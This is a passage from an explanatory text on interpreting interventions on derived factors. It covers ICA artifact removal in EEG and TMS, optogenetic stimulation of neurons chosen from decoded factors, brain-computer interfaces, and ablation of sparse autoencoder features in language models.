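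Re-referencing is an example of altering the sensors. An analyst might subtract the average of all the channels from each one. This changes what every channel measures but is not meant to remove a source, so the leadfield must change to match. In artifact removal, the analyst wants to know what the unaltered sensors would have recorded without the artifact, so the leadfield must stay the same.

Hipp and Siegel tested the effect of choosing the wrong reading. They used recordings from 20 people who watched two moving bars, and estimated gamma activity (50 to 100 Hz) in the visual cortex. Neck muscles produce activity in the same range and lie close to the back of the head. They removed an average of 38 muscle components from each person's recording (standard deviation 10.5). Gamma power rose when the bars appeared, and the rise was larger after cleaning than before (p = 0.027). When they also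 modified the leadfield, the wrong choice here, the rise was smaller than in either the cleaned or the raw data (p < 0.0004 for both).

Removing muscle activity can make a brain response larger as a percentage. Suppose that gamma power from the brain rises from 2 to 3 when the bars appear, and that muscles add 8 throughout. The raw total rises from 10 to 11, an increase of 10%. Without the muscles, the same brain response is an increase of 50%. Modifying the leadfield undoes this benefit, because virtual sensors that don't pick up the neck muscles also pick up less from the nearby visual cortex.

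The two cleaned analyses used the same edited voltages. They differed only in how the analyst interpreted the edit, and that difference alone turned an improvement into a loss. The phrase "the response after removing muscle components" is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as an instruction to raise total cholesterol.

The larger response in the correct analysis also does not prove that the 38 components contained only muscle activity. Hipp and Siegel assumed this but warned that, in practice, artifact components may carry some brain activity. Removing that activity could weaken the response or move its estimated source.

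### How brain activity leaks into an eye component

Suppose one electrode is near the eyes and another is further back. An eye signal e has the pattern (1, 0.1) and a brain signal b has the pattern (0.5, 1), so the recording is (e + 0.5b, 0.1e + b). ICA finds the eye pattern exactly, but its filter is slightly wrong, so it estimates the eye signal as e + 0.2b.

| | Front electrode | Back electrode |
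|---|---|---|
| Recording | e + 0.5b | 0.1e + b |
| Removed as eye activity | e + 0.2b | 0.1e + 0.02b |
| Cleaned recording | 0.3b | 0.98b |

The blink is gone, but so is 40% of the brain signal at the front electrode and 2% at the back. The brain signal was originally half as strong at the front as at the back and is now less than a third as strong, so the signal will seem to come from further back in the head.

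The analyst would have trouble noticing this. The eye component has a perfect blink pattern, and blinks dominate its time course because e is much larger than b. The two components also reproduce the original recording exactly, because the fitted pattern for the brain signal is (0.3, 0.98).

This kind of error can arise when the sources are correlated, because most ICA algorithms force their components to be uncorrelated and so cannot recover e and b correctly. The estimate e + 0.2b is uncorrelated with b when the covariance of e and b is −0.2 times the variance of b. The covariance could be negative if a person blinks less when the brain response is strong.

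When the person is not blinking, e is zero, but the procedure still subtracts the estimated eye signal, which is 0.2b. Researchers can therefore look for leakage by checking whether the cleaning changes data that contain no blinks.

### Effects that grow after cleaning

Bailey, Hill and colleagues (2025) carried out this check in *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts*. In the 2024 preprint, they analysed recordings from 63 people doing a Go/No-go task, in which people respond to one kind of stimulus and withhold their response to another. They discarded trials with data within 400 milliseconds of the peak of a blink, and trials in which the eye components alone contributed more than 50 µV at the front of the head. Removing the eye components should have made almost no difference to the remaining trials.

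Cleaning made a considerable difference at FPz, an electrode in the middle of the forehead. Bailey and colleagues compared Go and No-go trials during the P3, a brain response they measured from 315 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. After cleaning, the average difference between conditions grew from about 1 µV to about 2 µV, and the effect size (Cohen's d) rose from 0.627 to 1.051. In an analysis of all the electrodes together, the proportion of variance linked to the condition (partial eta squared) rose from 0.332 to 0.390.

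Removing brain activity can make a brain effect larger, and it did here because the eye components had absorbed more activity in one condition than in the other. The No-go P3 arises nearer the front of the head than the Go P3 and appears as a negative voltage at the forehead. Suppose that the voltage at FPz is −3 µV on Go trials and −2 µV on No-go trials, and that the eye components contain −1 µV of the No-go response and none of the Go response. Removing them leaves −3 µV on Go trials and −1 µV on No-go trials, so the difference doubles from 1 to 2 µV. These voltages are invented, but they give differences of the size that Bailey and colleagues reported.

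Removing components can also shrink a real effect. Bailey and colleagues analysed a second dataset, in which people judged whether pairs of words were related. The eye components had absorbed a difference in the same direction as the true one, and removing them made the effect at the front of the head smaller.

These comparisons rely on the uncleaned trials being close to the truth. This is reasonable, but 50 µV is a generous limit when the effect is about 1 µV. Small eye movements that differed between the conditions could have survived the selection, and some of the change would then come from removing real eye artifacts. Bailey and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because both tasks showed the stimuli straight ahead. They also found weak traces of the brain response in muscle components, which eye movements would not easily explain.

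Leakage affected other measures too. The estimated source of the P3 moved towards the back of the head, as the two-electrode example predicts. The shift was small, and Bailey and colleagues estimated a single source using a generic head model. A measure of connectivity between the forehead and an electrode further back also rose, though they could only speculate about why. They worry about surgeons who use EEG to help find the source of a patient's epilepsy, because those recordings are often cleaned in the same kind of way.

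When Bailey and colleagues required a higher probability before rejecting a component, the typical error at FPz on Go trials fell only from 1.587 to 1.565. This suggests that the error came mainly from how ICA had separated the signals, not from which components the classifier chose.

Their solution keeps the ICA components but changes the update rule. It subtracts an estimate of the eye signal only around detected eye movements, with a gradual transition at the edges, and removes only frequencies above about 15 Hz from muscle components. The error at FPz on Go trials fell to 0.399 and the estimated source no longer moved, but connectivity was still somewhat too high.

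We should expect a low error here, because the test used trials without eye movements, where the method leaves the eye components almost unchanged. The result does not show how much brain activity the method preserves during a blink. Bailey and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement in their blink-removal score to better preservation of the signal outside blinks, since their method reduces the blinks themselves by the same amount as an older one.

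### Cleaning the response to a magnetic pulse

Sometimes researchers intervene on the brain itself and then use ICA to clean the recording. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse that activates the cortex beneath it. EEG records the response as a series of peaks named by sign and approximate time. P30, for example, is a positive peak about 30 milliseconds after the pulse. The pulse also makes scalp muscles contract, creates electrical artifacts and can trigger a blink.

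In *The impact of Independent Component Analysis on TMS-evoked potentials*, Oostra, d'Angremont and colleagues (2026) processed the same recordings with no ICA, with one round and with two rounds. They had 22 usable recordings each for the left motor cortex and the left prefrontal cortex, with 51 single pulses at each site. The first round targeted blinks and large muscle and electrical artifacts, and the second targeted the remaining smaller artifacts.

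| Measure | No ICA | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, mean P30 | 8.89 µV | 6.36 µV | 3.84 µV |
| Motor cortex, mean P60 | 10.20 µV | 3.07 µV | 3.08 µV |
| Prefrontal cortex, recordings with a P30 peak | 4 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Prefrontal cortex, recordings with an N40 peak | 5 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 20 of 22 |

Without ICA, the first peak of the average prefrontal response reached about −400 µV, far too large to come from the brain, so some cleaning was clearly necessary. The amount of cleaning did not significantly change the N100, a later peak, at either site, so conclusions about the N100 depend less on it.

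The choice between one round and two is harder to judge. The second round reduced the motor P30 from 6.36 to 3.84 µV. It may have removed leftover muscle activity, part of the brain's response, or both. ICA is poorly suited to separating them, because the brain response and most of the artifacts follow the pulse at fixed delays. Oostra and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the assumption that the sources are independent.

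The growing number of prefrontal peaks is not conclusive either, because leftover artifact can also count as a peak. Oostra and colleagues counted a peak whenever a point in the right time window stood out from the five points on either side. Some of the difference between no ICA and one round also came from a later filter, which turned large artifacts into spurious oscillations if ICA had not removed them first.

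The pulse itself is a causal intervention, and comparing it with a suitable control can show what stimulation does to the brain. But the measured size of the effect also depends on the cleaning. Comparisons between brain areas are especially vulnerable to this, because prefrontal pulses caused more artifacts and led Oostra and colleagues to reject more components.

### Judging the cleaning by its results

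Researchers often judge a cleaning method by whether it makes a known effect easier to detect. Delorme (2023), in *EEG is better left alone*, used three public datasets with 13 to 18 people each, and measured the percentage of electrodes that showed a significant difference between two conditions. He repeatedly drew random samples of 50 trials from each condition to keep comparisons fair. Filtering out slow drifts helped most, with improvements of 13%, 47% and 57% in the three datasets. Removing eye components produced only a weak trend in one dataset. Removing muscle components produced a significant gain in only one dataset, a different one.

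These results are a good reason to doubt that ICA rejection routinely makes effects easier to detect in clean laboratory recordings. Delorme notes that the method may be more useful with noisier data, and that removing eye and muscle activity could still improve scalp maps and source estimates.

However, the percentage of significant electrodes is a poor guide to whether the remaining signal is correct. Zhang and colleagues examined five brain responses in recordings from 40 people and found that blinks differed between conditions for several of the five. In one task, people blinked earlier after correct responses than after errors, which produced a voltage pattern that a researcher could have mistaken for the brain's response to an error. Removing those blinks correctly would shrink the false effect and might well lower the percentage of significant electrodes.

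The leakage that Bailey and colleagues found could raise the percentage without improving the data. A decoder's accuracy has a similar weakness. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* warns that leftover eye activity can increase accuracy if it differs between the conditions being decoded.

Measuring the artifact itself is more informative. A blink creates a positive voltage above the eye and a negative one below it, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the lower voltage from the upper one to obtain a signal dominated by blinks. They compared this signal between conditions, both before and after ICA. ICA reduced the differences but usually did not eliminate them. Because some brain activity reaches the same electrodes, they also tested whether the remaining differences came from the brain response under study.

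This method shows whether the artifact is gone, but not whether the brain signal survived. The blink-free trials that Bailey and colleagues used provide evidence about the signal, so it makes sense to report both checks.

Hipp and Siegel suggest another safeguard: rejecting a component only if its activity does not vary with the task. This would keep components that contain a brain response, but it would also keep blink components whenever people blink in time with the task, and those blinks are the most likely to create a false effect.

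### Why the edit is not a causal test of the brain

If removing an eye component eliminates the difference in blink voltage and leaves trials without blinks unchanged, this is good evidence that the component contained mostly eye activity. If an apparent brain effect disappears at the same time, the analyst can also conclude that the effect depended on voltage from the eyes. Repeated ICA runs that find the same component, or tests with paralysed muscles or simulated artifacts, could provide further support.

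These conclusions concern the recording, since removing the component does not undo the blink. Someone whose eyes are closed when a picture appears does not see it properly, so Zhang and colleagues say it can still be useful to reject such trials after ICA has removed the blink voltage.

Deleting a component labelled "brain" is no more of a causal test. Let Δŝⱼ be the average difference between two conditions in the value of component j, and let aᵢⱼ be the component's weight at electrode i. The difference between conditions at that electrode is

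Δxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Δŝⱼ

Deleting component j removes the term aᵢⱼ Δŝⱼ. The analyst can calculate this term beforehand, so the result cannot reveal anything new about the brain. More complicated measures, such as source estimates, are harder to predict by hand, but they still come from the same recording.

If deleting one component abolishes the P3 difference between Go and No-go trials, that component carries the difference in recorded voltage. The neurons that produced this voltage may help to stop the person's response, or they may become active as a result of stopping, without influencing it. The recording could be the same in either case, and deleting the component would then have the same result. To tell the two possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to change the neurons' activity during the task and see whether people could still hold back their responses.

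## Stimulating neurons that carry a decoded factor

Optogenetics lets an experimenter change the activity of neurons while an animal is using those neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe how such tools have shifted research towards causal experiments and increased the demand for precision. Targeting a factor precisely is hard because light acts on cells, so the experimenter must first translate the factor into a list of cells to target.

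### From a factor to a list of cells

Experimenters usually inject viruses to make neurons produce light-sensitive proteins called opsins, some of which make a neuron fire while others stop it from firing. The neurons must also produce a calcium indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. One laser scans the tissue to record the glow. A second laser passes through a spatial light modulator, which displays a computed pattern called a hologram to shape the beam into several spots. Each spot traces a spiral over one cell body, and experimenters can target different neurons by changing the hologram.

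The technique limits which neurons can be chosen for stimulation. In *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025) could track about 600 neurons at once but stimulate fewer than 50. In one test, only about 42% of detected neurons responded to the light. The stimulating laser also disturbs the image, so activity readings during a pulse are unreliable.

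Some experimenters rank neurons by their weights in the factor's pattern, and others by their weights in a filter. A neuron can have a large filter weight just because it helps to cancel noise, like the second channel in the heartbeat example. Stimulating such a neuron would change the decoder's reading without changing the signal the decoder was meant to track. An experimenter who ranks neurons by filter weight should therefore check what each neuron does on its own.

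Lighting up the top few neurons is also a crude way to move a factor. Suppose the light adds the same amount of activity to each of k neurons. The share of this push, measured by squared length, that lies along the factor's pattern a is

(Σ aᵢ over the k stimulated neurons)² / (k Σ aᵢ² over all neurons)

If the factor has equal weights on 25 neurons and the light reaches five of them, the share is 25/(5 × 25), or one-fifth. The factor does not describe the other four-fifths of the activity, because the remaining 20 neurons would normally have become more active too. Stimulation aimed at a factor can therefore start mostly off-manifold. If the other 20 neurons then become active, the population moves back towards its usual pattern, and the experimenter learns something about how the cells are connected.

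### A slow dimension and a fast one

Vinograd and colleagues used this approach to study how a mouse's brain might sustain an aggressive state for a minute or more. They studied neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that earlier experiments had linked causally to aggression. Recordings from fighting mice had suggested that these neurons form a line attractor, a continuous line of states at which the population's activity can stay steady. If the activity is pushed along the line, it stays near its new position, but if it is pushed off the line, it returns. Recordings alone could not show whether the neurons kept themselves active or followed a slowly changing input from elsewhere.

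The microscope requires the mouse's head to be fixed, so the mouse cannot fight. Vinograd and colleagues therefore had the mice watch other mice fight, which activates many of the same neurons. In freely moving animals, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same whether the mouse was fighting or watching.

Their model has the form

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + b + noise
yₜ = Cxₜ + d + noise

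Here yₜ is the activity of the recorded neurons at time t, and xₜ contains the values of two factors, x₁ and x₂. The columns of C are the factors' patterns, and A determines how the factors change from one time step to the next. The model can switch between several versions of A and b. If a factor keeps a fraction λ of its value after each time step, its time constant is 1/|ln λ| steps. At ten steps per second, a λ of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 100 seconds, and a λ of 0.98 gives about 5 seconds.

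The fitted x₁ was slow and x₂ was fast, so the effects of light pulses 20 seconds apart should accumulate in x₁ but not in x₂. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of the effect of one pulse would remain when the next arrived. If each pulse added 1 unit, successive peaks would be 1, 1.82 and 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 2% would remain, and every peak would be about the same.

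Vinograd and colleagues recorded each mouse while it watched other animals, then removed those animals and spent 15 to 20 minutes fitting the model. They then stimulated the neurons in the dark. In eight mice, the effects of pulses to five x₁ neurons accumulated, because activity along x₁ decayed slowly and did not return to its starting level before the next pulse. In seven mice, each pulse to five x₂ neurons raised x₂ only briefly. When the researchers first used x₁ pulses to move the population's activity along the line and then stimulated x₂ neurons, the activity returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline.

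The paper calls the x₂ stimulation "off-manifold", meaning that it pushes activity off the line. Activity along x₂ also rises naturally when an intruder arrives, so the stimulation does not necessarily take activity outside the brain's usual patterns.

These predictions are a strong test because the model came from data recorded before the stimulation, and the choice of neurons does not guarantee that one factor will persist and the other will fade. Comparing x₁ with x₂ is also a better control than stimulating randomly chosen neurons, which Vinograd and colleagues found moved neither factor. Those neurons had no weight in either dimension, so stimulating them could not have raised either factor directly. The lack of effect shows only that the activity did not spread to the neurons that do have weight.

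The accumulation stopped after the third pulse. In the calculation above, the fourth peak would have been about a fifth higher than the third, so the linear account works only over a limited range. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line attractor has a finite length.

Vinograd and colleagues also checked that the stimulated x₁ neurons were about as active as they had been when the mouse watched a fight. Many studies do not make this comparison. Kravitz and Bonci (2013), in *Optogenetics, physiology, and emotions*, point out that emotional responses can be non-linear (for example, a drug may be rewarding at one dose and unpleasant at a higher one) and complain that researchers often fail to establish where on such a curve their stimulation falls. Vinograd and colleagues' check covers each neuron separately, but five neurons can each be within their natural range while their combined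 activity is unusual.

### Cells that the light did not target

Choosing neurons from a slow factor and then finding that their activity fades slowly is somewhat circular, because each x₁ neuron might simply be slow to quieten down, whatever its neighbours do. Several results from Vinograd and colleagues make this unlikely. When a mouse was alone in its cage, bursts of activity in x₁ and x₂ neurons faded at similar rates. When they excluded the five stimulated neurons and any others close enough for stray light to be a concern, activity still accumulated in the remaining x₁ neurons.

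They also stimulated 25 x₁ neurons one at a time. Activity rose in other x₁ neurons and decayed slowly, but changed little in x₂ neurons. About 36% of the pairs of x₁ neurons they tested had a stronger link than any link from an x₁ neuron to an x₂ neuron.

Mice with stronger links among x₁ neurons also had a more persistent x₁ factor when they watched fights (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). The sample is small, but the correlation connects an effect of the light with activity that occurred without it. Link strength did not predict how quickly x₁ rose when an intruder arrived (r² = 0.01). These results suggest that local connections help sustain the activity but input from elsewhere drives its rise.

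Stimulating the neurons had no overt effect on the mouse's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that their sustained activity makes a mouse aggressive. It is still strong evidence that the neurons help to sustain one another's activity. In earlier work, reactivating neurons that respond when a mouse watches a fight did provoke aggression, but Vinograd and colleagues note that those neurons may have been a different subset from those that form the line attractor.

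### Inhibition without a target list

A companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024), recorded neurons in the same region in female mice during mating. It found a slow dimension with an average time constant of about 111 seconds, compared with about 25 seconds for the next slowest. In three freely moving mice, the researchers used light to inhibit the local network, without using the factor to choose the cells. The population's activity left the line attractor during the inhibition and returned to the nearest resting point on it afterwards.

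Liu and colleagues refitted the model without data from the periods of inhibition or the 20 seconds after each one. The refitted model predicted the path the activity took back to the line. This result is less circular than a factor rising when its top-weighted neurons are stimulated, because nobody had picked cells by their weights and the model had not been fitted to the recoveries it predicted.

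Broad inhibition has the disadvantage of changing much more than one factor. The male was also still present, and input from him might have helped restore the activity. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues interrupted the male's mating for one to five minutes by stimulating neurons in his brain, and activity along the female's slow dimension stayed high throughout. This makes input from the male a less convincing explanation, since the activity does not seem to depend on continuous contact with him.

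Activity along this dimension was higher in trials where the female spent more time accepting the male (r² = 0.62 across 50 trials), and the line attractor disappeared on days when she was unreceptive. These are correlations, and the inhibition experiment did not test whether moving activity along the line changes how receptive she is.

### Matching the cells to the action

In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) measured a change in behaviour. They trained mice to push or pull on a fixed joystick while a sensor recorded the force. The two actions use the same forelimb muscles in slightly different proportions.

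The researchers recorded neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for movement and learning. They fitted a linear decoder to predict from the activity at peak force whether the mouse was pushing or pulling. The decoder treated a neuron's activity as evidence for a push if its weight was positive and for a pull if its weight was negative. From each of these two groups, they chose the same number of neurons with the largest weights, between four and eleven depending on the session.

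About 2 milliseconds after the force passed 3 grams, the system stimulated one of the two groups with light for 100 milliseconds. On other trials it stimulated neither group. Across 21 sessions with ten mice, stimulating the push group made pushes stronger and stimulating the pull group made pulls stronger. Stimulating the group that did not match the action had no significant effect on the force.

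This design rules out the light having startled the mouse, warmed the tissue or boosted movement in general, because then stimulating either group should have affected both actions. The force was also measured without the decoder, so the effect cannot come from using one model both to choose the neurons and to score the result. Stimulating either of two types of striatal neuron, D1 or D2, increased the matching force, although the classical view is that D1 neurons promote movement and D2 neurons suppress it. The samples were fairly small, however. The D2 result comes from nine sessions with five mice.

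The experiment is good evidence that these neurons influence the force of an action already under way, but weaker evidence that the striatum uses the decoder's weighted sum. If later brain areas used the same push-minus-pull axis as the decoder, stimulating pull neurons during a push would lower the value on that axis and should weaken the push. Stimulation did move the decoder's output in both directions, but the push did not weaken significantly. Separate signals for pushing and pulling would explain the forces better than a single axis, though an effect on the opposite action might have been too small to detect.

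The method of choosing neurons adds to this doubt. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues wanted to stimulate as many neurons as they could, so they made both groups the size of the smaller side. The group on that side therefore included every neuron with a weight of the right sign, regardless of rank. Sorting neurons by whether they were more active during pushes or pulls might have produced much the same groups. The researchers did confirm that the push group was more active during pushes and the pull group during pulls, which makes it unlikely that they had mainly chosen noise-cancelling neurons.

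Decoders fitted to activity before the action gave the largest weights to different neurons. The experiment used only the decoder for peak force to guide the light, so it did not test whether the earlier activity helps to prepare the action.

Moving a decoder's reading does not always change behaviour. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained mice to feel a rough or smooth surface with their whiskers and lick one of two spouts to report which. A decoder used activity in the touch area of the cortex to predict whether the mouse was about to choose correctly. On half of the trials where it predicted an error, the system stimulated neurons that favoured the correct answer. On some trials where it predicted a correct choice, the system stimulated neurons that favoured the wrong answer. In seven mice, stimulation moved the decoder's reading in the intended directions, but the researchers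 saw no change in the mice's choices.

The decoded activity may still influence the choice. The light may have reached too few neurons or come at the wrong moment, or other pathways may have compensated. Zhang and colleagues also say that signals about the coming choice are sparse in this area and hard for a simple linear decoder to capture. But if they had reported only the decoder's output, the stimulation would have looked like a success.

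### Rival factors with the same top neurons

A successful stimulation may also support more than one factor. Two factors could each have equal weights on 25 neurons and share only five of them. Their patterns would have a cosine of 0.2 (about 78 degrees apart) and describe quite different activity. If the experimenter stimulates only the shared neurons, both factors rise by the same amount. An analyst whose model contains only the first factor will credit the whole effect to it.

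The 40 neurons that belong to just one of the factors could help distinguish them. If the 20 that belong only to the first factor become active after the pulse and the other 20 stay quiet, the first factor describes the circuit better. Vinograd and colleagues' results for unstimulated neurons are valuable because they distinguish x₁ from x₂, but they do not exclude a third factor that contains most of the x₁ neurons with somewhat different weights.

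A change in behaviour is less helpful here, because if stimulating the five shared neurons makes a mouse pull harder, the result fits both factors equally well. To tell the factors apart, the experimenter would need to stimulate listed neurons that the factors do not share.

### Factors that span brain regions

Some researchers fit factors to whole brain regions instead of individual neurons. The neuroscientist Kafui Dzirasa and his collaborators call these factors electome networks and hope to use them to find targets for treating mental illness. Talbot, Dunson and colleagues recorded voltages from 11 brain regions in 26 mice for *Estimating a brain network predictive of stress and genotype with supervised autoencoders* (2023). For each second of data, they calculated the strength of the signal in each region at 56 frequencies and how closely the signals in each pair of regions matched at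 those frequencies, which gave 3,696 measurements.

They fitted ten factors and required one of them to predict whether the mouse was in a stressful situation. That factor scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single factor from a model fitted without the stress labels scored only 0.76.

Talbot and colleagues choose a stimulation target by looking for a region and frequency with large weights, both in the region's own signal and in its links with other regions. The stress factor was less active under stress and had large weights in the prefrontal cortex at 1 to 4 Hz. They therefore suggest that stimulating the prefrontal cortex at low frequencies could make a stressed mouse's brain activity more like an unstressed mouse's, and they say this would test whether the network is causal.

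The supporting evidence in Talbot and colleagues' paper is indirect. In an earlier experiment, researchers stimulated the thalamus, another region with large weights, in time with prefrontal waves at 3 to 7 Hz. The mice spent less time immobile when hung by the tail, which researchers interpret as a sign of reduced stress. But that experiment was done before the factor was identified, and its frequencies only partly overlap with the factor's. Talbot and colleagues also cite two studies that used their method to design a stimulation protocol, but such a protocol could work, and be useful to a doctor, even if the factor was not the reason it worked.

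The problem of rival factors is severe at this scale because one region may belong to many networks. Talbot and colleagues fitted another model to predict whether the mice carried a mutation linked to bipolar disorder. The resulting factor was almost identical to the stress factor (cosine 0.99), whereas randomly chosen factors from the two models had an average cosine of 0.38. They interpret the similarity as a biological finding, since mice with the mutation are known to be resilient to stress. But stimulating a target chosen from one factor would change both, so a change in behaviour could not show which label described the network better.

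### How finely the light must be aimed

An experimenter could try to move the whole factor instead of its top few cells. Johnsen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control*, used a simulation to test how many independent lights this would take. They built a network of 1,024 spiking neurons whose factors control a simulated reaching movement, and placed a grid of 1,024 lights over it. They removed the signal that specified the reach direction, so a controller had to steer the factors along the intended path using light alone. Every 10 milliseconds, the controller compared the factors with that path and calculated a new pattern of light.

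When Johnsen and colleagues grouped the lights into 200 independent channels, the controller achieved about 85% of its best performance. Steering a few factors therefore took far fewer channels than neurons, though more channels than factors. The controller also needed feedback. When it planned all the light in advance, it did little better than no stimulation if it had a few channels, and worse if it had many.

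In a second set of simulations, the controller had to estimate the factors from recordings, and stimulation and recording split a total of 100 channels. An almost even split worked best, reducing movement error by about 66%, with about 94% of reaches going in the intended direction. Many laboratories combine numerous recording channels with one light source, an arrangement that performed poorly in the simulation.

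A real brain would be harder to control because each light would reach many more cells. The simulated tissue had 125 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with roughly 65,000 in a realistic model. Johnsen and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of feedback control of factors in a living animal.

Their simulation also could not test whether factors cause behaviour, because they built the network so that its factors completely determined the movement. Steering a factor accurately does not keep the rest of the population's activity natural. Johnsen and colleagues expect that keeping it within the full range of normal patterns would require control of individual neurons. In a real experiment, a change in behaviour might therefore come from the unnatural activity rather than from the factor.

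### When the experimenter supplies the decoder

In a brain–computer interface, electrodes record neurons in an animal's motor cortex, and a decoder chosen by the experimenter converts their activity into the movement of a cursor. According to *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties of the cortical neural circuits for voluntary motor control in non-human primates* (2019), the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and the decoder completely defines how their activity moves the cursor.

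When the decoder's reading controls the cursor, the decoded factor causes the cursor's movement by construction. The cursor responds only to that reading, which removes the ambiguity that affects other interventions on a weighted sum. Stimulating a few neurons with large weights would therefore be a good test. But the result would not be a discovery about the brain, because the experimenter created the causal link and could have made another factor causal by using another decoder.

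Testing which readings the animal can learn to produce is more informative. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) discusses an experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys control a cursor through a decoder of their neural activity, then changed the decoder. The researchers had first identified the few dimensions that contained the population's characteristic activity. The monkeys readily learned new decoders that they could control with patterns within these dimensions, but had more difficulty with decoders that required patterns outside them.

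The monkeys had difficulty producing new activity patterns even when the decoder rewarded those patterns. This is evidence that the connections between neurons limit the patterns they can produce, at least over the time the monkeys had to learn. The simplicity of laboratory tasks might also help explain why activity occupies only a few dimensions, but if it were the whole explanation, the monkeys should have produced the new patterns.

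The evidence applies to the set of dimensions as a whole. Rotating the factors within that set changes the factors and which neurons rank highest in each, but not which patterns lie inside or outside the set. The monkeys' successes and failures would therefore support every rotated version equally.

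## Switching off sparse autoencoder features in a language model

A researcher can pause a language model while it processes a prompt, remove one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from its activations, and let the later layers finish. This edit is unusually precise, but its result can still wrongly suggest that the feature is a mechanism or that it isn't.

### Subtracting a feature

An ablation takes five steps:

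1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and save the activations x.
2. Encode x to get the feature values, and decode those values to get the reconstruction x̂.
3. Calculate the error term e = x − x̂, which is everything the SAE leaves out.
4. Set the chosen feature's value zᵢ to zero, decode again and add e back.
5. Pass the result to the later layers and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

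The fourth step produces x̂ − zᵢdᵢ + e, which equals x − zᵢdᵢ. A researcher can therefore subtract the feature's pattern, multiplied by its value, from x without calculating the error. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) makes the edit this way.

Some researchers drop the error term and run the later layers on the reconstruction alone. Suppose the activations are (5, 3), the reconstruction is (4, 2) and the error is (1, 1). The feature to be removed contributes (4, 0), and the later layers multiply the two activations.

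| Comparison | Output before | Output after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept in both runs | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 12 |
| Error dropped from both runs | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 8 |
| Error dropped only from the ablated run | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 15 |

In the last comparison, damage from the SAE's poor reconstruction is mistaken for an effect of the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by dropping the reconstruction error from both runs when they study the direction of a feature's effects. They keep the error in when they measure the model's accuracy.

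Keeping the reconstruction error is better for finding mechanisms, because the later layers then receive the model's own activations with one change. Without the error, they receive reconstructions, which makes the model a slightly different system. But the error may contain part of the signal that the feature represents, and ablating the feature doesn't remove that part.

### Choosing the replacement value

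*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation on the grounds that ablation has no strength to tune. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that every ablation does have a strength, and that the data determine it if the researcher doesn't. They studied individual neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted.

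Their scale gives a neuron's unedited value a dose of +1 and its value on the partner statement a dose of −1. If m is the midpoint of those two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the unedited one, then writing in a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value of 2. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the researcher meant to remove. The doses grow in magnitude as the two values get closer.

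Zero is a more natural choice for most SAE features because they are inactive on most inputs. If a feature has the value 6 on one statement and 0 on its partner, zeroing it gives a dose of −1. This reasoning does not apply to a feature that is active on almost every input.

Mean ablation replaces the feature's value with its average over a set of prompts. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with a value of 50, its average is 0.5. Mean ablation removes almost all of the feature's activation where it fires, but also adds a little of its pattern to the other 99% of tokens. Resampling copies the value from another prompt, so for this feature it would usually insert a zero and occasionally a 50, and the results depend on which prompts the researcher draws from.

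### Predicting an ablation from activity

An SAE has thousands of features, so researchers usually ablate the ones whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence does not generally determine what an edit will do.

An example with two prompts shows why. Suppose two features have activations (1, 0) on the first prompt and (3, 0) on the second, and the model's outputs are 1 and 3. The output could equal the first activation, or the first activation plus five times the second. Both rules fit because the second activation is zero on both prompts. But if an edit raises the second activation by 1, the output would stay the same under the first rule and rise by 5 under the second. Replacing the five with another number could give any effect, positive or negative, and the rule would still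 fit. No statistic calculated from the two prompts could distinguish these rules.

The same argument works with more prompts. The differences between their activations span a set of directions, and the prompts provide no information about how the output changes outside that set. If the average edit points even partly outside that set, its effect could be any number. Guo and colleagues tested edits on groups of at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most ten directions. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

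The proof assumes that we know nothing else about the model, and it doesn't apply if the activations vary in every direction. A researcher who has the model can also calculate the gradient and predict an ablation's effect by summing the earlier first-order formula, −zᵢdᵢ·∇F(x), over the edited tokens.

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's prediction with that of a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token. They used four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1) and tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

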